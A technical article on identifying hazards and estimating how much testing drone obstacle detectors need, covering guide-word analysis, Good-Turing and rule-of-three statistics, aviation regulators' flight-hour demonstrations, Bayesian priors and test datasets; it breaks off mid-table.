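For a large bird, the analysts first state that the detector should report the bird early enough for the drone to turn. They then pick a part of the scene, here the bird itself, and one of its properties, such as its apparent size. "Less" could mean that the bird has folded its wings to dive, so it fills fewer pixels. By the limit that Kapoor and colleagues used for aircraft, a bird with a 1.5-metre wingspan would be large enough to track at about 245 metres, which gives 12 seconds of warning at a closing speed of 20 metres per second. Folded to 0.3 metres, the same bird gives about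 2.4 seconds. A heavy drone that needs two seconds to move aside would have only 0.4 seconds to detect the bird and decide what to do, so "diving bird" should be listed separately from "bird".

The same steps give different problems for a sheet of plastic drifting off a building site. "More" applied to transparency means clear film. The camera then records mostly the background, and the detector may find no object. One of Zendel and colleagues' additional guide words covers irregular change over time, which, applied to shape, suggests a sheet that folds and opens as it drifts. If the software estimates distance from apparent size, a sheet 40 metres away that folds to half its width would appear to be 80 metres away, just when the drone needed to turn.

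Other guide words suggest further entries:

| Guide word | Large bird | Drifting plastic sheet |
|---|---|---|
| No | The software has no category for birds and discards the detection | A plain white sheet has no texture for stereo cameras to match |
| More | A flock confuses the tracker, which joins different birds into one path | Sunlight off the surface overexposes the picture |
| Part of | A tree hides everything except one wing | The sheet blows onto the drone and covers one of its two cameras |
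| As well as | The bird's reflection moves across the water below | A crane stands behind the sheet |
| Reverse | The bird attacks the drone instead of fleeing | A gust blows the sheet back after it has cleared the path |
| Faster | The bird closes from the side before the tracker has enough frames | Strong wind carries the sheet at the drone's own speed |

The analysts then turn each useful entry into a scenario by giving it values. For example, a clear sheet two metres wide might drift across the route at five metres per second, 40 metres ahead of the drone, with a low sun behind it. The analysts can drop combinations of values that physics or the operational design domain rules out. They should be more careful about dropping those that only seem unlikely, because the analysis doesn't measure how likely they are.

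The list also needs scenes with no obstacles, to test for false alarms. In *An Experience Report on Requirements-Driven Model-Based Synthetic Vision Testing*, Murschitz, Zendel and colleagues tested a prototype detector for a light aircraft on computer-generated scenes, some of which showed only ground and sky. The hard edges of mountains caused some of the false alarms in these empty scenes, but most came from city backgrounds, which a delivery drone flies over much of the time.

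### What guide words can miss

The method depends heavily on the people using it. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) lists two of the method's limitations as its reliance on the analysts' skill and how quickly the number of combinations grows as a team goes into more detail. Each of the 884 combinations in *CV-HAZOP* covers only one property. Pairing them would give about 390,000 pairs, far too many for people to discuss. Teams therefore have to choose which pairs to consider, and may well overlook one like hovering over water.

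HAZOP is also limited by its assumption, explained in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), that a problem can arise only when something deviates from the intended design. If Amazon is right about Tolleson, nothing on the drones deviated from the design, so an analysis of the cameras and software alone could have missed the accident. An analysis that included the rooftop scan would have had a good chance of finding it, because HAZOP's guide word "before" would readily lead analysts to consider a scan made before a crane goes up.

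An operator can use accidents like these to test how well its analysts identify hazards. It can ask a team that has not read the accident records to list hazards, then check whether the list includes those behind the accidents, such as "cable above a climbing drone". Four accidents are too few to score a team reliably, but a team that misses the hazards in two of them probably needs a different mix of people.

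### Estimating what the records lack

However long the list is, it will be incomplete. The operator can estimate how incomplete its records are with a rule that Alan Turing devised while working on the Enigma code. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953, and it is usually called the Good-Turing rule:

chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of encounters

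Suppose the log contains 1,000 encounters, and 12 types of obstacle appear in it exactly once. The chance that the next encounter is with a type not yet in the log is then about 12 ÷ 1,000, or 1.2%.

To see why this works, imagine that the log already includes the next encounter, making 1,001. If the encounters are in random order, each is equally likely to be last. The last one is of a new type only if that type appears nowhere else in the log. The chance of a new type is therefore the expected number of types seen exactly once among the 1,001 encounters, divided by 1,001. The operator can count only the first 1,000, but this barely changes the estimate.

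Twelve is a small count, so the estimate is rough. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025) compares several ways to calculate a margin of error. A formula based on the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, gives a 95% range of about 0.6% to 2.1%. The better choice here, by the paper's rule, would be a formula that also uses the number of types seen twice. With eight such types, the range would be about 0.2% to 2.2%.

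For the invented operator, 1.2% of 50 encounters a year is 0.6, or one obstacle of an unseen type about every 20 months. The target is less than one collision per 1,000 encounters. If the drones hit every obstacle of an unseen type, they would have 12 collisions per 1,000 encounters even if they avoided everything in the log. To meet the target, they would have to avoid more than 11 of every 12 obstacles of unseen types. Even thorough testing on the known types can't show that they would, so the operator also needs evidence that the detector responds to unfamiliar objects in general.

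If no type appeared exactly once in the log, the rule would estimate the unseen share at zero, but the upper bound from the Poisson formula would still be about 0.37%, nearly four times the operator's whole allowance for collisions.

### When the estimate fails

The calculation treats encounters as independent draws from one unchanging mix of obstacles. In Tolleson, two drones hit the same crane within ten minutes, so those encounters were not independent. If the log held no other crane, counting both collisions would make "crane" a type seen twice and lower the estimate of what is missing. The operator should count each crane once per day, however many drones encounter it.

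The operator also has to decide what counts as a type, and the choice can greatly affect the estimate. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) took 14 activities recorded by wearable motion sensors and split them by sensor tilt and movement intensity into 78 combinations. The share of use with little supporting data rose as the categories became finer. In their most detailed version, about 95% of use fell into categories with fewer than five examples. An operator that splits "bird" by species and light will also find many more types seen only once. One that calls everything "obstacle" can bring the estimate down to zero without making its drones any safer. A reasonable rule is to put two obstacles in the same type only if a test against one would be good evidence about the other, and to fix the types before counting.

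This operator would need 20 years to collect a thousand encounters, so it would have to pool its records with other operators or with the maker. The pooled log helps only if the others fly in similar places. Staged encounters do not belong in the log, because their mix depends on what testers chose to stage. No mathematical method removes the need for these assumptions. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no method can estimate the unseen share reliably for every possible mix of hazards.

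The mix may also contain a great many hazard types that are each very rare. Developers of self-driving cars often look for conditions that trigger a failure, fix the failure and search again. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there are enough rare triggers, finding enough of them may cost more than anyone can afford. A drone operator would recognize such a mix if the number of types that appear only once in its log kept growing almost as fast as the number of encounters.

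A new route breaks the assumption of an unchanging mix most directly. Suppose all 1,000 encounters come from suburban deliveries, and the operator then moves a fifth of its flying to a river valley with herons, fishing lines and cables between the banks. If 15% of the encounters there are with types missing from the log, the chance that any given encounter across the fleet is with a missing type becomes 0.8 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 15%, or about 4%. That is more than three times the original estimate and well outside its margin of error, which covers only chance variation in the old mix. A new season can have a similar effect on an old route, for example when children start flying kites.

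The operator should therefore keep a separate count for the river valley. At 10,000 flight hours a year there, it can expect about ten encounters in the first year, too few for a useful estimate. Until it has more, it will have to rely mainly on guide words, local maps and people who know the river.

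## How much testing a safety target demands

An operator with a hazard list knows what to test but not how many times the drone has to succeed. That number can be calculated easily from the safety target, and it is large for a target as strict as the invented operator's. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but staged encounters rarely are.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a detector misses a share p of encounters, and the result of one encounter has no effect on the next. It gets through a single encounter without a miss with probability 1 − p, and through n encounters in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. When n is large enough to bring this down to 0.05, a detector that bad would produce a clean run only one time in 20. A tester who sees a clean run can then rule out p, and anything higher, at 95% confidence:

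(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. It also gives the upper confidence bound, the highest miss rate still compatible with the results. After 300 encounters without a miss, the bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%.

The 95% means that a detector with a miss rate of p or worse would pass the test at most one time in 20. The chance that this particular detector has a miss rate below p also depends on how good it was likely to be before the test, so it need not be 95%.

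Raising the confidence level takes fairly little extra testing compared with tightening the target. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes 2,302 encounters without a miss at 90% confidence, 2,995 at 95% and 4,603 at 99%. Halving the permitted miss rate doubles the number required at each confidence level.

### Sixty years of flying

The simplest trial to count is an hour of flight. The hypothetical operator would need to fly about 3 million hours without a collision to show a rate below one collision per million hours. At 50,000 hours a year, that would take 60 years, far longer than any release of the detector would stay in service.

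The operator can count encounters instead of hours. With one encounter per 1,000 hours, the system may fail in at most one encounter in 1,000, so the operator needs 2,995 encounters without a failure. If the drones wait to meet obstacles in service, collecting that many encounters still takes about 3 million hours.

This testing is faster only because the team creates encounters instead of waiting for them to happen. Amazon describes tests that included erecting a crane and flying a helicopter in the drone's path. A team that stages 20 encounters a day could finish 2,995 in about 150 days.

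The permitted miss rate depends on how often the drones meet obstacles in service, which staged encounters can't measure. If the operator estimates the encounter rate from one year with 50 encounters, the true rate could, by chance, be as high as about 1.27 per 1,000 hours. The permitted miss rate would then be one in 1,270, and the operator would need about 3,800 staged encounters without a miss.

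A test can allow one miss, but it then needs about 4,744 encounters to support the same claim. The longer test is easier for a good detector to pass. A detector that misses one encounter in 10,000, ten times better than the target, has about a 74% chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a miss and about a 92% chance of getting through 4,744 with no more than one.

The operator has to choose between these plans before testing starts. Suppose it aims for 2,995 clean encounters, has one miss, and then continues to 4,744 as if that had been the plan. A detector that misses exactly one encounter in 1,000 would pass this combined test about 7.6% of the time, so the real confidence is about 92%. If the developer retrains the model after the miss, the operator can't simply add the earlier encounters to the new count.

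### What repetition costs

The rule of three applies only to independent trials, and repeated flights at the same object are not independent because they share its shape, its colour and often its background. If Amazon flew at its test crane 100 times, it would learn a lot about how well its drones detect that crane but rather little about how well they detect other cranes.

Suppose a team flies at 30 objects 100 times each and records no misses. If the 3,000 runs were independent, they would just about meet the target. Statisticians measure the dependence with the within-object correlation. It is 0 if runs at the same object are no more alike than runs at different objects, and 1 if every run at an object gives the same result. The usual correction is:

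effective number of runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per object − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 3,000 runs provide as much evidence as about 275 independent runs. The bound rises to about 1.1%, 11 times the target.

A correlation of only 0.1 can greatly weaken the evidence from a test. Suppose a detector has trouble with one object in ten and misses those objects on one run in ten, for an overall miss rate of 1%. A random set of 30 objects has about a 4% chance of containing none of the difficult ones, in which case the team would see no misses however many runs it flew. The correction is approximate and, in some cases, cautious. If difficulty varied more smoothly between objects, following a beta distribution, the same results would give a bound of about 0.44%, still over four times the target.

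More flights at the same 30 objects hardly help. With a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of flights cannot exceed 300, however many the team makes. The table shows what it would take to reach an effective number of 2,995.

| Runs at each object | Different objects needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 5 | 839 | 4,195 |
| 10 | 570 | 5,700 |
| 100 | 327 | 32,700 |

Five or ten runs at each object is probably a sensible compromise, because setting up a new object usually takes more work than another pass at an old one. Finding several hundred different obstacles is still difficult, and even 839 different kites would test detection of only one kind of hazard.

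The correlation is hard to measure. If the detector never misses, the results can't show how its misses cluster. The team could instead measure how much the detection distance varies within and between objects. This is a rough substitute, since a detector might pick out most cranes at a similar distance but miss one kind entirely. In the extreme case, where the detector either always or never detects a given object, the 3,000 runs count as 30, and the bound is about 9.5%.

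The mix of objects also matters. At the earlier rate of one kite per 200 obstacles, 2,995 representative encounters include about 15 kites. If the drone misses none of the obstacles, the test rules out overall miss rates above 0.1%, but it rules out only kite miss rates above 18%. The looser bound on kites may be acceptable for the overall target, but not for an operator whose new route crosses a park where people fly kites.

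Obstacles of types missing from the log are harder to account for. By the Good-Turing estimate, they make up 1.2% of encounters, 12 times the 0.1% that the target allows for all misses. The operator has to divide the permitted misses between known and unseen types:

0.988 × miss rate on known types + 0.012 × miss rate on unseen types ≤ 0.001

If the detector misses 5% of obstacles of unseen types, those misses use up more than half the allowance. The miss rate on known types then has to be below about 0.04%, and showing this requires about 7,400 encounters without a miss. To support the 5% figure, the operator needs another 59 encounters without a miss, each with a different type of obstacle that the developer kept out of the training data. Because each of the two figures could be wrong 5% of the time, the operator can claim only about 90% confidence in both together. The share of encounters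 that involve unseen types, estimated at 1.2%, is also uncertain. If it were 2.1%, near the top of its range, a 5% miss rate on unseen types would exceed the target even if the detector never missed an obstacle of a known type.

### The FAA's durability and reliability demonstration

Aviation authorities already use statistical testing to approve whole drones. In the United States, the maker of a low-risk drone can earn a type certificate through a durability and reliability demonstration, a long series of flights without a serious failure. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) limits "low-risk" to electric drones that fly no higher than 400 feet and stay under a kinetic energy cap, with at most 20 drones per pilot.

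The FAA judges the aircraft as a whole, mainly through flight tests. In the Federal Register, it declined commenters' request to require the DO-178C standard for the critical software of the Wingcopter 198, a 53-pound delivery drone, though it would accept DO-178C as one option. Flight tests suit learned detection better than a line-by-line check of the code would.

The number of test hours depends on where the drone will fly. The FAA first proposed to base the testing on population density, but by the time it issued the Wingcopter criteria in 2022, it had decided that density was a poor guide to how many people a drone puts at risk. A city route might follow a greenway with few people on it, and an industrial area with few residents might be crowded during working hours. The FAA now bases the hours on the operating environment the applicant describes, so a drone needs fewer hours for crop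 work in the countryside than for delivering parcels in a city. The published criteria give no figure because the FAA settles the details with each applicant separately.

Applicants found this hard to plan for. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), an FAA-sponsored university study, followed several of them for 23 months. The FAA disrupted their budgets and test plans when it changed how it set the hours. An early estimate that certification would take 90 days was far too low, and after two and a half years only a few companies had reached the critical flight tests. Matternet, whose M2 was the first non-military drone to earn a US type certificate, says the FAA's evaluation took four years. The second went to a drone from Airobotics, according to The Robot Report.

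The FAA counts four kinds of failure: loss of flight, loss of control, leaving the permitted area, and an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. Loss of flight includes hitting an obstacle, so a collision with a crane would count. When a commenter asked what percentage of failures the FAA would accept, it said it would accept none. According to the Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for Wing's Hummingbird drone, the FAA may reset the accumulated hours to zero after a failure, depending on how much redesign is needed. Once a drone has started the demonstration, the maker must report all of its flights, so it cannot leave out failures.

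The demonstration requires very little evidence about rare obstacles. The maker doesn't have to show that the drone can detect and avoid obstacles unless it asks the FAA to approve that ability. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, wanted the FAA to make this compulsory for the Wingcopter. The FAA replied that there are several ways to reduce the risk of collision, and pointed to a requirement that the pilot be able to reroute the drone. Rerouting won't help with an unmapped crane that the pilot doesn't know about. The later criteria for the Hummingbird replaced the rerouting requirement with a requirement that the drone keep accurately to its planned path, which may run into the crane.

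Droneport Texas, a drone company, also commented that the Wingcopter should undergo a bird-strike test, because a flock can overwhelm a drone's ability to dodge. The FAA considered the test unnecessary, since a small, slow drone is less likely to hit a bird and has nobody on board. For the Hummingbird, ALPA suggested that systems for avoiding birds and flying debris should meet a set failure rate, such as one failure per billion flight hours. The FAA declined to set any figure. Its reasoning makes sense for a 15-pound drone, whose crash would usually harm few people, but a type certificate is therefore poor evidence of how well a drone avoids birds.

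In one case, the FAA initially asked for more than any test could show. In its proposal for the Hummingbird, it wrote that a landing drone should always stay well clear of all people and other obstacles. Wing and three industry groups objected that nobody could demonstrate this, and statistically they were right. Even 3,000 landings without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of one in 1,000. The FAA replied that its wording only illustrated the limits of the test, and that it would accept results that did not lead to an unsafe condition.

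Individual conditions get even less repetition. ASTM's practice, which reflects the FAA's requirements in 2020, calls for at least three drones but often only three flights in a condition, such as at night or in a particular kind of weather. The drone must fly in its maximum wind and gusts at least once. The practice lists obstacle avoidance, with towers and "long linear infrastructure" as examples, only as a scenario to consider. Three flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63%. They can reveal a drone that can't cope with a condition at all, but most of the statistical evidence has to come from the total hours.

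The arithmetic is more explicit in European guidance. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) uses the rule of three by name, counting each flight hour as a trial and each loss of control as a failure. At SAIL III, where the tolerable rate is one loss of control per 1,000 hours, the rule requires 3,000 hours without one. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) uses the same rule in *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*, with 30 hours at level I, 300 at level II, 3,000 at level III and 30,000 at level IV. It considers the method infeasible above level V. The invented operator's target is as strict as the tolerable rate at level VI, so the CAA would probably agree that ordinary flying can't show the target has been met.

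EASA does not require applicants to show that their test hours behave like independent trials, and it considers 95% confidence "largely sufficient" given the other uncertainties. This approach is reasonable for loose motors and dropped radio links, which can occur in any hour of flight. It works less well for obstacles, which the invented operator would expect to encounter only about three times in 3,000 hours. A detector that missed one obstacle in ten, 100 times the permitted rate, would have about a 74% chance of completing those hours without a collision. If the maker had surveyed the test route in advance, there might be no encounters at all.

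The CAA warns that accumulating flight hours does not allow accurate analysis of some systems, including software. It recommends methods such as model checking and measuring how much of the code the tests exercise, but these reveal little about a learned detector. EASA still allows the flight-hour method at level III, but its *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS* treats it as an alternative that applicants must discuss with their national authority. The main route is to declare that the drone meets a set of design objectives.

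### The classic limits

Researchers had found much the same limits with conventional software decades earlier. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, examined aircraft systems that must fail no more than about once in ten million to a billion hours. It showed that black-box testing of such a system would take impractically long. Some drone operations have similar targets. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) sets a target of one mid-air collision per billion flight hours where air traffic services keep aircraft apart. Showing this through flight alone would take 3 billion hours without a collision, or 60,000 years of the invented operator's flying.

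Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular remedy of having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, modest testing of each would support a very strong claim about the group. But experiments had found that separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that the failures were independent enough would take about as much testing as establishing the claim directly.

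Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that someone who starts with almost no opinion about a system, and then sees it run for some time without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. By this reasoning, after one year without a collision, the invented operator would have a 50% chance of another clean year and only about a 5% chance of flying the next million hours without a collision. They also examined other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering practice and a record of declining failures, and found that combining them would help but would not be enough to validate the most demanding targets.

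Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. The US road death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone and would need other methods.

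These arguments are strongest against tests that wait for danger to arise. The hypothetical operator needs a miss rate of one in 1,000 encounters, which is modest by Butler and Finelli's standards, and it can avoid the 60-year wait by staging encounters. Ordinary flights meet obstacles in their real proportions without anyone having to know them, but in a staged test the operator has to choose the mix, and it can't include obstacles that nobody has thought of. Importance sampling, which searches for the most dangerous scenarios in simulation and corrects for how rarely they occur, can reduce the number of runs but still depends on knowing the real mix.

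### Crediting earlier evidence

Regulators of larger aircraft have always required evidence beyond flight hours. For vertical take-off aircraft in the "enhanced" category, EASA asks for at least 150 hours of function and reliability flights, plus another 150 if the aircraft has new technology with a safety-critical function. By the rule of three, 300 hours without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below one per 100 hours, so nearly all the confidence in such an aircraft has to come from other evidence, such as design analysis and tests of its parts.

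Bayesian methods can include such evidence in the calculation. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible miss rate, and update it with the test results. If the prior treats every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the invented operator needs 2,994 clean encounters, one fewer than before. Any meaningful reduction has to come from a prior that reflects what the operator already knows.

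Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, returned to Kalra and Paddock's question with a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor rarely has good grounds for a complete prior, so the method requires only a limited belief, such as being 90% sure that the miss rate is no higher than one in 10,000. It then assumes the least favourable prior that fits. If the test is clean, this is one in which the detector either only just achieves one in 10,000 or only just fails the target of one in 1,000. The calculation is then simple:

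odds of meeting the target = odds before the test × (0.9999 ÷ 0.999)^n

Each clean encounter raises the odds by about 0.09%. An operator that starts 90% sure has odds of 9 to 1. To be 95% sure, it needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes 830 clean encounters.

| Confidence before the test that the detector misses no more than one in 10,000 | Clean encounters needed to be 95% sure of meeting the target |
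|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

An operator that starts out 50% confident that the target is met needs more encounters than under the zero-failure bound, because the cautious assumptions add more encounters than such a weak belief removes. At 95%, it would need no tests because it would already be sure enough. Zhao and colleagues found that prior knowledge can greatly reduce testing if the design gives strong grounds for expecting safety, but that some targets remain too strict to verify in practice.

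The drawback is that the operator must justify a belief stronger than the one it wants to prove. With testing alone, it would need about 23,000 encounters without a miss to be 90% sure that the miss rate is below one in 10,000. Inspecting a learned detector's code provides little evidence for such a belief, so the operator would have to rely on simulation, experience with similar detectors or a second sensor.

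The second sensor is probably the most promising of these. If a camera system and a lidar system each miss one obstacle in 100, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same obstacle only once in 10,000. The operator could support each figure of one in 100 with 299 clean encounters. But dense smoke impairs both cameras and lidar. If one encounter in 500 took place in smoke thick enough to blind both, the drone would miss at least one obstacle in 500, which is twice the permitted rate. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to voting programs. The operator would have to test the sensors together in the conditions most likely to make both fail.

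A clean test also doesn't correct an overconfident prior. If the evidence justified only 50% confidence at the start, 830 clean encounters would justify only about 68% confidence that the detector meets the target, though the operator would report 95%. Even with its original prior, one miss in 830 encounters would leave the operator only about two-thirds sure, less sure than before the test. This holds even if the detector could have only the two miss rates in the calculation, because a miss is ten times as likely at the higher rate.

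Regulators already give credit for earlier evidence without using a Bayesian formula. EASA lets applicants replace some flight hours with laboratory tests if they can show that the tests give at least the same confidence in the design. The CAA lets an operator begin at level II, over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, the operator may move to level III, over areas with up to 5,000. Conditions must otherwise stay the same, and the operator must address any new hazards in the more crowded areas. Any change to the drone must also not undermine the earlier results, which would be hard to show for a retrained detector.

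The FAA is less willing to count evidence other than flights. A drone industry group, the Small UAV Coalition, proposed that a maker that had found and fixed the cause of a failure should lose flight hours only in proportion to the remaining risk. The FAA said it did not expect analysis to be part of the demonstration, and it kept the decision about lost hours for itself. This is harsh on a maker that has fixed a loose connector, but it is easier to defend for a learned detector, because its developer can rarely be sure why it missed an obstacle.

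An operator that uses a prior should also report the result without it, so that a regulator can see how much of the claim depends on the operator's earlier beliefs. Without the prior, 830 clean encounters give an upper bound of about 0.36%, more than three times the target.

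## Testing detection of animals, debris, cables and other rare objects

An operator that needs 830 clean encounters, or 2,995, can run recorded flights through the detector, stage encounters with real objects, or generate synthetic images by rendering a whole scene or pasting an object into a photograph. It will probably need all three methods, because recordings contain few rare objects, staged flights are slow, and a detector may not respond to a synthetic cable as it does to a real one.

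| Source | Realism | Cost | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded flights | Real objects and backgrounds, but the view can't change when the drone turns | Low to replay, high to film and label | Up to millions of pictures, with few rare objects |
| Staged encounters | Real object, sensor and manoeuvre, but at a site and with objects the tester chose | High for each encounter | Tens a day |
| Synthetic or edited pictures | Uncertain until someone compares them with real ones | Low once the scene exists | Thousands or more |

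### How small a cable looks

Engineers often express a camera's focal length in pixels, which makes it easy to work out how large an object will appear:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × width of object ÷ distance

For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a bird with a one-metre wingspan spans 25 pixels at 40 metres, and a cable one centimetre thick spans a quarter of a pixel. Each pixel averages the light that falls on it, so a black cable against a white sky darkens a line of pixels by about a quarter, which software can find fairly easily. The cable more or less disappears against a hedge, where neighbouring pixels may already differ by more than that. The cable's length helps detection because hundreds of pixels in a row change by a similar amount, but a detector designed for compact objects may not use this.

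Kapoor and colleagues used a 14-pixel minimum for aircraft. If the same minimum applied to birds, this camera could track the bird from 71 metres away. The cable would be at least 14 pixels wide only within 0.71 metres of the camera.

Detection depends on how many pixels reach the model, and developers often shrink pictures to save computing. Peterson, Mayers and colleagues (2026), in *LRDDv3*, trained the same type of detector on 4K pictures of distant drones, once with the pictures shrunk to 640 pixels across and once to 1,920. The F1 score, which combines the share of objects detected with the share of reports that are correct and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.48 at the smaller size and 0.80 at the larger. Shrinking a 4K picture to 640 pixels across reduces a bird 25 pixels wide to about four. The camera's specification doesn't give the size of picture the model processes, so an operator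 should ask the maker.

### What public recordings hold and lack

Amazon's Airborne Object Tracking set, with about 164 hours of video, comes closest to what an operator needs because two aircraft flew planned encounters for it. But AIcrowd puts the lowest filming height at about 150 metres above the ground, which is higher than most small drones are allowed to fly, and the aircraft in the planned encounters are typically 600 to 2,000 metres away. The set includes labelled birds, but detecting or missing one did not affect a team's score in the contest. The *Airborne Object Tracking Dataset* page in the Registry of Open Data on AWS lists the set as not updated, so these gaps are likely to remain.

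Two datasets from Drexel University cover drones as obstacles. *LRDDv2* (Rouhi, Patel and colleagues, 2025) has 39,516 pictures of drones at up to 350 feet (107 metres), and about 8,000 of them include the distance to the drone. LRDDv3 has 102,532 pictures, nearly all with the distance. It also has labels for birds and airplanes in the pictures.

Birds are the best covered of the rare hazards. *MVA 2025 Small Multi-Object Tracking for Spotting Birds Challenge* (Kondo, Ukita and colleagues, 2025) describes 211 videos of hawks, crows, sparrows and waterfowl, filmed from drones. The team released 166 of them, 128 with labels. *AirBirds* (Sun, 2022) describes a year of pictures from an airport, in which 88% of the birds are smaller than 10 pixels. *Introducing AOD 4* (2024) adds pictures of birds and of three kinds of aircraft.

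| Set | Size | Labelled objects | Distance to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne Object Tracking, described by AIcrowd | 5.9 million pictures | All airborne objects | Planned aircraft only |
| LRDDv2, by Rouhi and colleagues | 39,516 pictures | Drones | About 8,000 pictures |
| LRDDv3, by Peterson and colleagues | 102,532 pictures | 93,652 drones, 6,031 birds, 722 airplanes | Target drone only |
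| Bird-spotting set, by Kondo and colleagues | 108,192 pictures | 371,690 birds | None in the labels |

None of these sets has a category for cables, cranes or drifting debris. Even the bird videos are hard to use for avoidance. Kondo and colleagues' annotators labelled every bird as "bird", because people can't reliably identify the species when birds appear so small. With the 1,000-pixel camera, a sparrow 24 metres away and a hawk 120 metres away could both span ten pixels, but only the sparrow would need an immediate response. There is also no accepted test for birds that an operator could use. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025), which deals with cameras that protect birds of prey at wind turbines, found no standard test or acceptance procedure for such systems, either in the literature or in practice.

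The number of images in a dataset can also be misleading. LRDDv3's images come from 128 video clips filmed on 17 days, and the target was always a DJI Mini 3. For estimating a miss rate, these images are closer to 128 encounters with one object than to 100,000 encounters.

For both LRDD sets, the researchers let a detector propose labels and then corrected them by hand. This saves a lot of work, but a person correcting the proposals may overlook the same faint bird that the detector overlooked, and the test will then never count it as a miss. Peterson and colleagues also dropped clips in which the drone left the frame for a time or did not move enough to vary the background. That makes sense for training data, but an object on a collision course stays at nearly the same place in the picture, so the rule may have removed some of the most relevant clips.

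A tester can check the labels by having someone label a random sample from scratch, without the proposals, and counting the objects missing from the original labels. Running the detector on another group's recordings checks whether it has learned the features of one camera or site. On a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1, a detector trained on LRDDv3 scored 0.54 on LRDDv3's test pictures and 0.49 on an unrelated set called Det-Fly. One trained on the two earlier LRDD versions scored only 0.33 on Det-Fly.

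### Staging encounters with real objects

To test detection of kites, cables and plastic sheets, a team has to put the object in front of a drone. The team can suspend a cable between two masts, tow a sheet behind a second drone, drop a bag from above or throw an object.

Staged tests can produce many encounters if the set-up is simple. Hughes, in *Flight testing autonomous detect and avoid technology for drones*, reports that Iris Automation recorded 16,000 encounters between aircraft and drones carrying its camera system, Casia, over three years in the Nevada desert, often flying 50 in a morning. Every encounter had some height separation, and none was head-on because that was too dangerous with a pilot in the other aircraft. Iris simulated the head-on cases and used the real flights to validate the simulation, so it could not check the simulation against real flights in the most dangerous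 geometry. Kapoor and colleagues used uncrewed aircraft on both sides, so they could fly head-on, at closing speeds of up to 40 metres per second. If the obstacle is a foam bird or a cable that breaks away, a team can even let the drone hit it.

Mandaokar and Rinner ran the most detailed of these experiments, with balls about 10, 20 and 30 centimetres across. They first kept the drone still and swung each ball at it 50 times in the light, 50 times in the dark and 30 times in smoke, for 390 trials in total. The software computed a dodge but did not carry it out. They then flew the drone, and it avoided the ball in all 20 indoor attempts, which used a safety tether, and all 39 outdoor attempts. If the 59 attempts were independent, they would rule out a failure rate above about 5% for these three balls, but they would be much weaker evidence about other objects.

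The test site can limit the measured detection distance. Indoors, where the throws began about five metres away, a hovering drone began to dodge when the largest ball was 3.0 to 3.5 metres away on average. Outdoors, with throws from at least ten metres, the average was 8.2 metres. The faster outdoor throws may account for some of the difference, but the indoor figure probably reflects the size of the room as much as the range of the radar. If the detection distance grows when the tester moves the starting point of the throws back, the original set-up was limiting it.

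The drone may also react to the test equipment instead of the obstacle. A drone that turns away from a towed sheet may have detected the drone towing it, and one that stops before a suspended cable may have detected the masts. To check for this, testers can repeat some runs with everything in place except the obstacle. These blank runs also measure false alarms, though many runs are needed. Mandaokar and Rinner flew eight runs in which the ball passed at least a metre away or moved away from the drone, and the drone never dodged. Eight runs without a false alarm rule out only false-alarm rates above 31% of such passes.

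A staged test also needs an independent record of where the obstacle was. Mandaokar and Rinner used optical motion capture, which failed in the smoke. They therefore could not report the radar's position error in smoke, where radar should have its greatest advantage over cameras. Outdoors, a satellite-positioning logger attached to a larger obstacle would avoid this problem.

### Synthetic and edited pictures

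Kapoor and colleagues tested their ViSafe system in simulation and in flight, so their results give some idea of how well simulation matches flight. They built a virtual copy of the test airfield from satellite images and maps, added trees and clouds, and sent the rendered images to the same type of computer that the drone carries. They simulated head-on, overtaking and crossing encounters, each above and below the horizon, in ten combinations of weather and light. They ran each case 200 times, for 12,000 runs in total. Flight testing took about 80 hours, and their comparison covers 17 encounters. Without ViSafe, the two aircraft came unsafely close every time.

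| Encounter | Unsafe approaches in simulation | Unsafe approaches in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft above the horizon | 605 of 6,000 | 0 of 6 |
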